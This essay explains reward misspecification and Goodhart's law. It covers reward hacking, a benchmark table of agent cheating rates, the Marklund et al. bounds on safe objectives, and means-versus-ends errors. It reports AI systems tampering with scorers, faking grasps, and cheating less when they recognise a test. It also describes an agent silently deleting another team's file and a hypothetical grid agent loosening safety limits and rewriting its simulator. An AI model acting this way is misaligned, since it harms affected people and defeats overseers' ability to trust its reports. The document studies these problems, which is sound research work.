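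The program favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator is good at satisfying. It measures skill by how rarely a random policy would do as well. If one random policy in a thousand would match the operator's results, the utility function gets about 10 bits of credit, minus one bit for each bit of its length. The perverse walker, who supposedly hates the park but goes there daily, gets almost no credit because nearly any random policy would do better at avoiding the park. Shah's function, which rewards exactly what the person does, gets enormous credit but takes about as long to write as the behaviour, so the credit and the length penalty roughly cancel. The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's proof by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is one of the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer would need.

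The researchers who made the proposal tried the calculation on a very small example, but they don't know, even in principle, how to identify the separate computations inside a neural network's model of the world. The search might turn up chess programs, evolution or thermostat-like devices, which pursue simpler goals than people do, and do so more reliably, so the program that recognises the operator would have to be very robust. If the model's concepts differ greatly from human ones, a preference for simple utility functions could lead to a strange one. The researchers also accept that people may not be well described as maximising anything, in which case the best-fitting utility function might give high scores to outcomes that the operator would reject. They think it more likely that people are close enough to maximisers for the method to work, and they consider this a question for experiments.

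## What happens when an approximate objective is optimised

Every known way of obtaining an objective leaves errors in it, but a roughly right objective may be good enough. Some planners drove better after training on flawed driving scores, and exam marks work well enough for schools. How much the errors matter depends largely on how hard the optimiser searches for a high score.

### How search finds the errors

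Suppose a household robot chooses between tidying plans by how little clutter a camera would see afterwards. The camera makes ordinary mistakes, such as missing a sock under the sofa. Suppose also that the plans' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the camera's errors vary just as much and are unrelated to quality. If the robot takes the best-scoring of 1,000 plans, its choice will on average be about 2.3 units better than a typical plan, compared with 3.2 if the camera made no errors. The robot still does much better than chance, and having more plans to choose from would help it.

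Suppose one plan in a million throws everything in the room out of the window. The camera then detects no clutter, so this plan outscores any proper tidying. A search through 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of including such a plan, but a search through ten million almost certainly includes one. The robot then picks it, even though the score still ranks nearly all plans sensibly.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a program gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them about reward hacking. One concerns a simulated humanoid robot in a standard test of walking. The test normally restarts when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues removed this rule to see what would happen.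 They wanted as many different gaits as possible, and sorted them by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. The robot came close to a share of zero for both feet, which had seemed impossible, by falling over and pushing itself along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air. The height rule had also been excluding gaits that nobody would call walking, and no one had thought to exclude them separately.

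Reward hacking illustrates *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In the computer game NetHack, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Programs succeed too rarely for researchers to train them on success alone, so researchers often use the game's score, which rises when a player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there. Learned judges can be exploited in the same way. One robot trained on people's choices put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

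### How often AI agents cheat

Language-model agents now carry out long tasks in software, and testers can count how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

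| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same tests.

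The cheating rate depends heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from another benchmark, which it describes as unfinished. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, Fable's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. These results are tentative, but if a model cheats less when it knows it is being tested, its rate on any test it recognises will understate how often it cheats in actual use.

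Capable language models usually understand what an instruction means, but training on a bad score can still make them act against it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) gave language models tasks with a clearly stated intent, such as answering within a word limit. They trained some copies on a reward that matched the intent and others on one that favoured something else, such as exceeding the limit. Copies trained on the matching reward went against the intent in 5% of cases on average, compared with 87% for the others. Yan and Hewitt deliberately chose bad rewards that conflicted with the intent, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a reward that is roughly right.

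### How much a safe objective has to contain

Most known cases of reward hacking did little damage, and designers could usually fix the score once they noticed the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when that approach would fail in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could therefore raise its score by loosening the limits and rewriting the simulator so that its code still passed, even though this would increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

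In their model, an *outcome* can be a complete record of what the agent observes, such as years of logs from the grid. The designer's true reward, $r^*$, gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how its environment works, but it maximises a proxy, $\hat r$, that the designer fixed beforehand. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by reference to two baselines:

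- The *contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the best average reward available from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wants. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. For the grid, it is the value of carrying on under human management.
- The *primordial value*, $\bar V$, is the best average reward that results from expertly maximising a score that contains no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with a random score might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, so they expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero. The spread of the true reward in this case is $\bar\sigma$.

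A safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, lies between the two, and any lower average counts as catastrophic.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they reveal nothing about what the agent will be able to bring about. If the agent still averages at least $V^\dagger$, then the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward must satisfy

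$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; D\bigl(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\bigr),$$

where

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The factor $D$ is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other factor depends on *attainability*, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, which is the chance that a capable agent aiming for exactly outcome $o$ could achieve it, averaged over the environments it might face. The designer doesn't know beforehand which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to work for many possible sets of them. In the simplest version of the proof, with an attainability of one in a billion, the agent ends up in one of a billion situations, each with its own set of attainable outcomes. The outcome the proxy ranks highest in each set must be safe, which takes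 $D$ bits per set.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, is 0.001. Then

$$D = 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 4.48 - 0.50 = 3.98 \text{ bits}.$$

With an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy has to carry about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

Collecting that much information isn't obviously out of reach. A choice between two clips supplies at most one bit, so a designer would need at least 4 billion choices. At five seconds per choice, 10,000 people could make them in about 14 weeks of full-time work. Real choices supply less than a bit when they are predictable or inconsistent. Language models also learn from far more than half a gigabyte of human writing, though nobody knows how much of it bears on what a particular designer values.

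Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But $D$ depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If half of all terabyte-long logs were safe, a single bit would be enough to pick out a safe one. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 and attainability at one in a billion gives these bounds:

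| Baseline term | Cost per situation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4 bits | 0.5 gigabytes |
| One in a million | 9 bits | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 19 bits | 2.4 gigabytes |
| One in $2^{8\text{ trillion}}$ | 4 trillion bits | 500 million terabytes |

Only the last row is on the scale that Marklund and colleagues describe. In their simplified reading of the formula, the baseline term is roughly the share of outcomes that are safe. A one-terabyte log has $2^{8\text{ trillion}}$ possible contents, so in that row only about one of them would be safe. The designer doesn't have to rule out the gibberish that makes up nearly all random logs, because the agent already knows which logs its environment can produce.

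The result is much more sensitive to attainability. If the most attainable outcome had a one in a thousand chance instead of one in a billion, the bound would fall to about 4,000 bits, or 500 characters of plain text.

### Whether values carry over to similar outcomes

The theorem's weakest assumption is that values are independent across outcomes, so someone's dislike of a blackout on Monday is no evidence of how they would feel about one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now applies to groups, and an agent attains a group by attaining any outcome in it.

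They argue that this is unlikely to help much. Suppose that actions have predictable results and that whenever one outcome in a group is attainable, so are all the others. A group is then exactly as hard to attain as any of its members, and the bound doesn't change. They describe the second assumption as an extreme form of the reasonable idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

It doesn't fit the grid very well. The group "the lights stay on" includes logs with and without rain on Tuesday, and the agent can't choose the weather. If a group contains a billion outcomes, and each has an independent one in a billion chance of being attainable, the agent can attain at least one of them 63% of the time. The bound then falls from 4 billion bits to about six. Real groups probably lie between these extremes, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to later work.

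Six bits would be enough only if the agent already grouped outcomes as the designer does, and much of the designer's intent lies in that grouping. The grouping would have to separate a loosened safety limit from a repair, even if both led to the same number of outages. Language models can do some of this grouping for everyday tasks, such as recognising modelling clay as an art supply.

The theorem also covers only objectives that Marklund and colleagues call *consequentialist*, which score an outcome without regard to the actions that led to it. An outcome can be an entire log, so objectives that score whole paths are still covered. An objective that scores the actions themselves would fall outside the theorem, for example one that rewards the coding agent for doing what a human engineer would do next. But people want advanced AI partly for things that nobody knows how to do, such as curing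 cancer, and a score for imitating people doesn't reward an agent for working out how to do them.

It is also unclear whether present AI systems maximise any fixed objective. Developers usually train a model on a score for a limited time and then freeze the model. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model isn't explicitly maximising the score when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. They leave open the question of when frozen models are safe.

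### Means treated as ends

Some errors in an objective arise because people choose some things for their own sake and others as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. In the second case, an assistant that learns to value vegetables for their own sake has mistaken a means for an end, and may cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

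Optimising an approximate objective can do far more damage than the size of the error suggests. The researchers' example has three abstract states, which could stand for home, an airport and a holiday. Each day at home is worth 0, and with effort the traveller has a one in a hundred chance of leaving for the airport. A day at the airport is worth −1, and the next day is a holiday worth 100, after which the traveller goes home. A full cycle averages 102 days, so travelling is worth $(100-1)/102$, or about 0.97 a day.

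Suppose a program learns all of this correctly except that it assigns the airport a reward of 5, a twentieth of the value of the holiday. Under this learned reward, going on holidays averages $(100+5)/102$, or about 1.03 a day, while staying at the airport averages 5. An assistant that maximises the learned reward keeps the traveller at the airport for ever, where the true reward is −1 a day, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight tendency to reward a state for what it leads to has this effect, provided that the holiday is valuable enough and the chances to take one are rare enough.

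Common methods of learning from comparisons can cause this confusion. People judging a clip may consider where it ends, as they seemed to in Knox and colleagues' van game. A program built on the assumption that they only add up the reward within the clip can learn how promising each state is instead of how good it is. Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens with unlimited comparisons between single steps, if the comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of the two.

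The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example. The researchers expect similar trouble wherever people can rarely return to the best states but can stay in unpleasant ones that lead to them. Hints don't cause this trouble if they cancel out, as Ng, Harada and Russell proposed, because waiting at the airport then earns no reward.

### When a rough objective is enough

An approximate objective can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts with a spread of harmless policies, $P_0$, and shifts probability towards those with higher proxy scores:

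$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}.$$

Here $\hat f(\pi)$ is the average proxy score of policy $\pi$, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimises. They proved that even if proxies are limited to a tiny amount of information, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ improve on the current value, as long as some of the starting policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law.

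Suppose half of the tidying robot's plans tidy the room well, with a true value of 0.6 and a score of 1, and nearly all the rest tidy it badly, with a true value of 0.4 and a score of 0. One plan in a million throws everything in the room out of the window, with a true value of −1 and a score of 10.

| Optimisation, $\lambda$ | Chance of emptying the room | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
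| 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.29 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

A little optimisation improves the result, but somewhat more produces a plan that wrecks the room. To choose the best amount of optimisation, the designer would have to know how rare that plan is and how highly it scores, and a designer who knew this could forbid the plan instead.

The defence of the Outcome Pump relied on the same idea, since a mild rule mostly selects among outcomes that were already likely. Developers of language models use this idea when they keep a model close to its original version during training or stop training early. This also limits what the model can achieve, which is reasonable for tidying a room but less so for curing cancer, where ordinary plans don't work.

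Continued feedback reduces how much a designer has to specify in advance. In the simplest version of the theorem, the outcome that a fixed proxy ranks highest must be good in each of a billion situations, but only one of them will arise. A designer who waits to see which one it is might have to supply only a few bits of information. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could take corrections as it works and ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave it to future research to establish when this would prevent a catastrophe.

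Correcting flawed objectives has had mixed results. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that played Pokémon and earned reward for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. It got stuck in the first town, where animated flowers and water kept producing slightly new screens. Its designer made the test for novelty stricter, and the program then explored the rest of the map. In StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemies, so they let the enemies' shields recover and then damaged them again. After researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

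Correcting one agent may not stop others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. In experiments where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Feedback also doesn't help if the first mistake is a blackout that nobody can undo.

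A planner can also treat its score as uncertain. Suppose the tidying robot assigns a 95% probability to only clutter mattering, in which case emptying the room is worth 10, and a 5% probability to the furniture mattering too, in which case emptying the room is worth −1,000. The average is −40.5, so the robot leaves the furniture alone or asks the owner. But this works only if someone has included the possibility that furniture matters. The designer can't solve this by including every possible reward, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, no policy is acceptable under all of them.

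Averaging over possible meanings doesn't avoid the information bound either. The proof by Marklund and colleagues also covers an agent that maximises its best estimate of the true reward, given everything the designer has told it. Such an agent assumes that values are independent, so it has no reason to think that an untouched room is better than an empty one unless the designer has said so.

The agent would do better if it treated the room as evidence. The owner has kept the furniture there, so probably wants it. An agent that reasoned this way could fall back on leaving things alone, which is worth $V_0$ in the model. The theorem excludes this because the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues include learning from the environment among their suggestions, but don't work out how much it would help. The evidence can mislead, since most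 rooms also contain things their owners intend to throw away.
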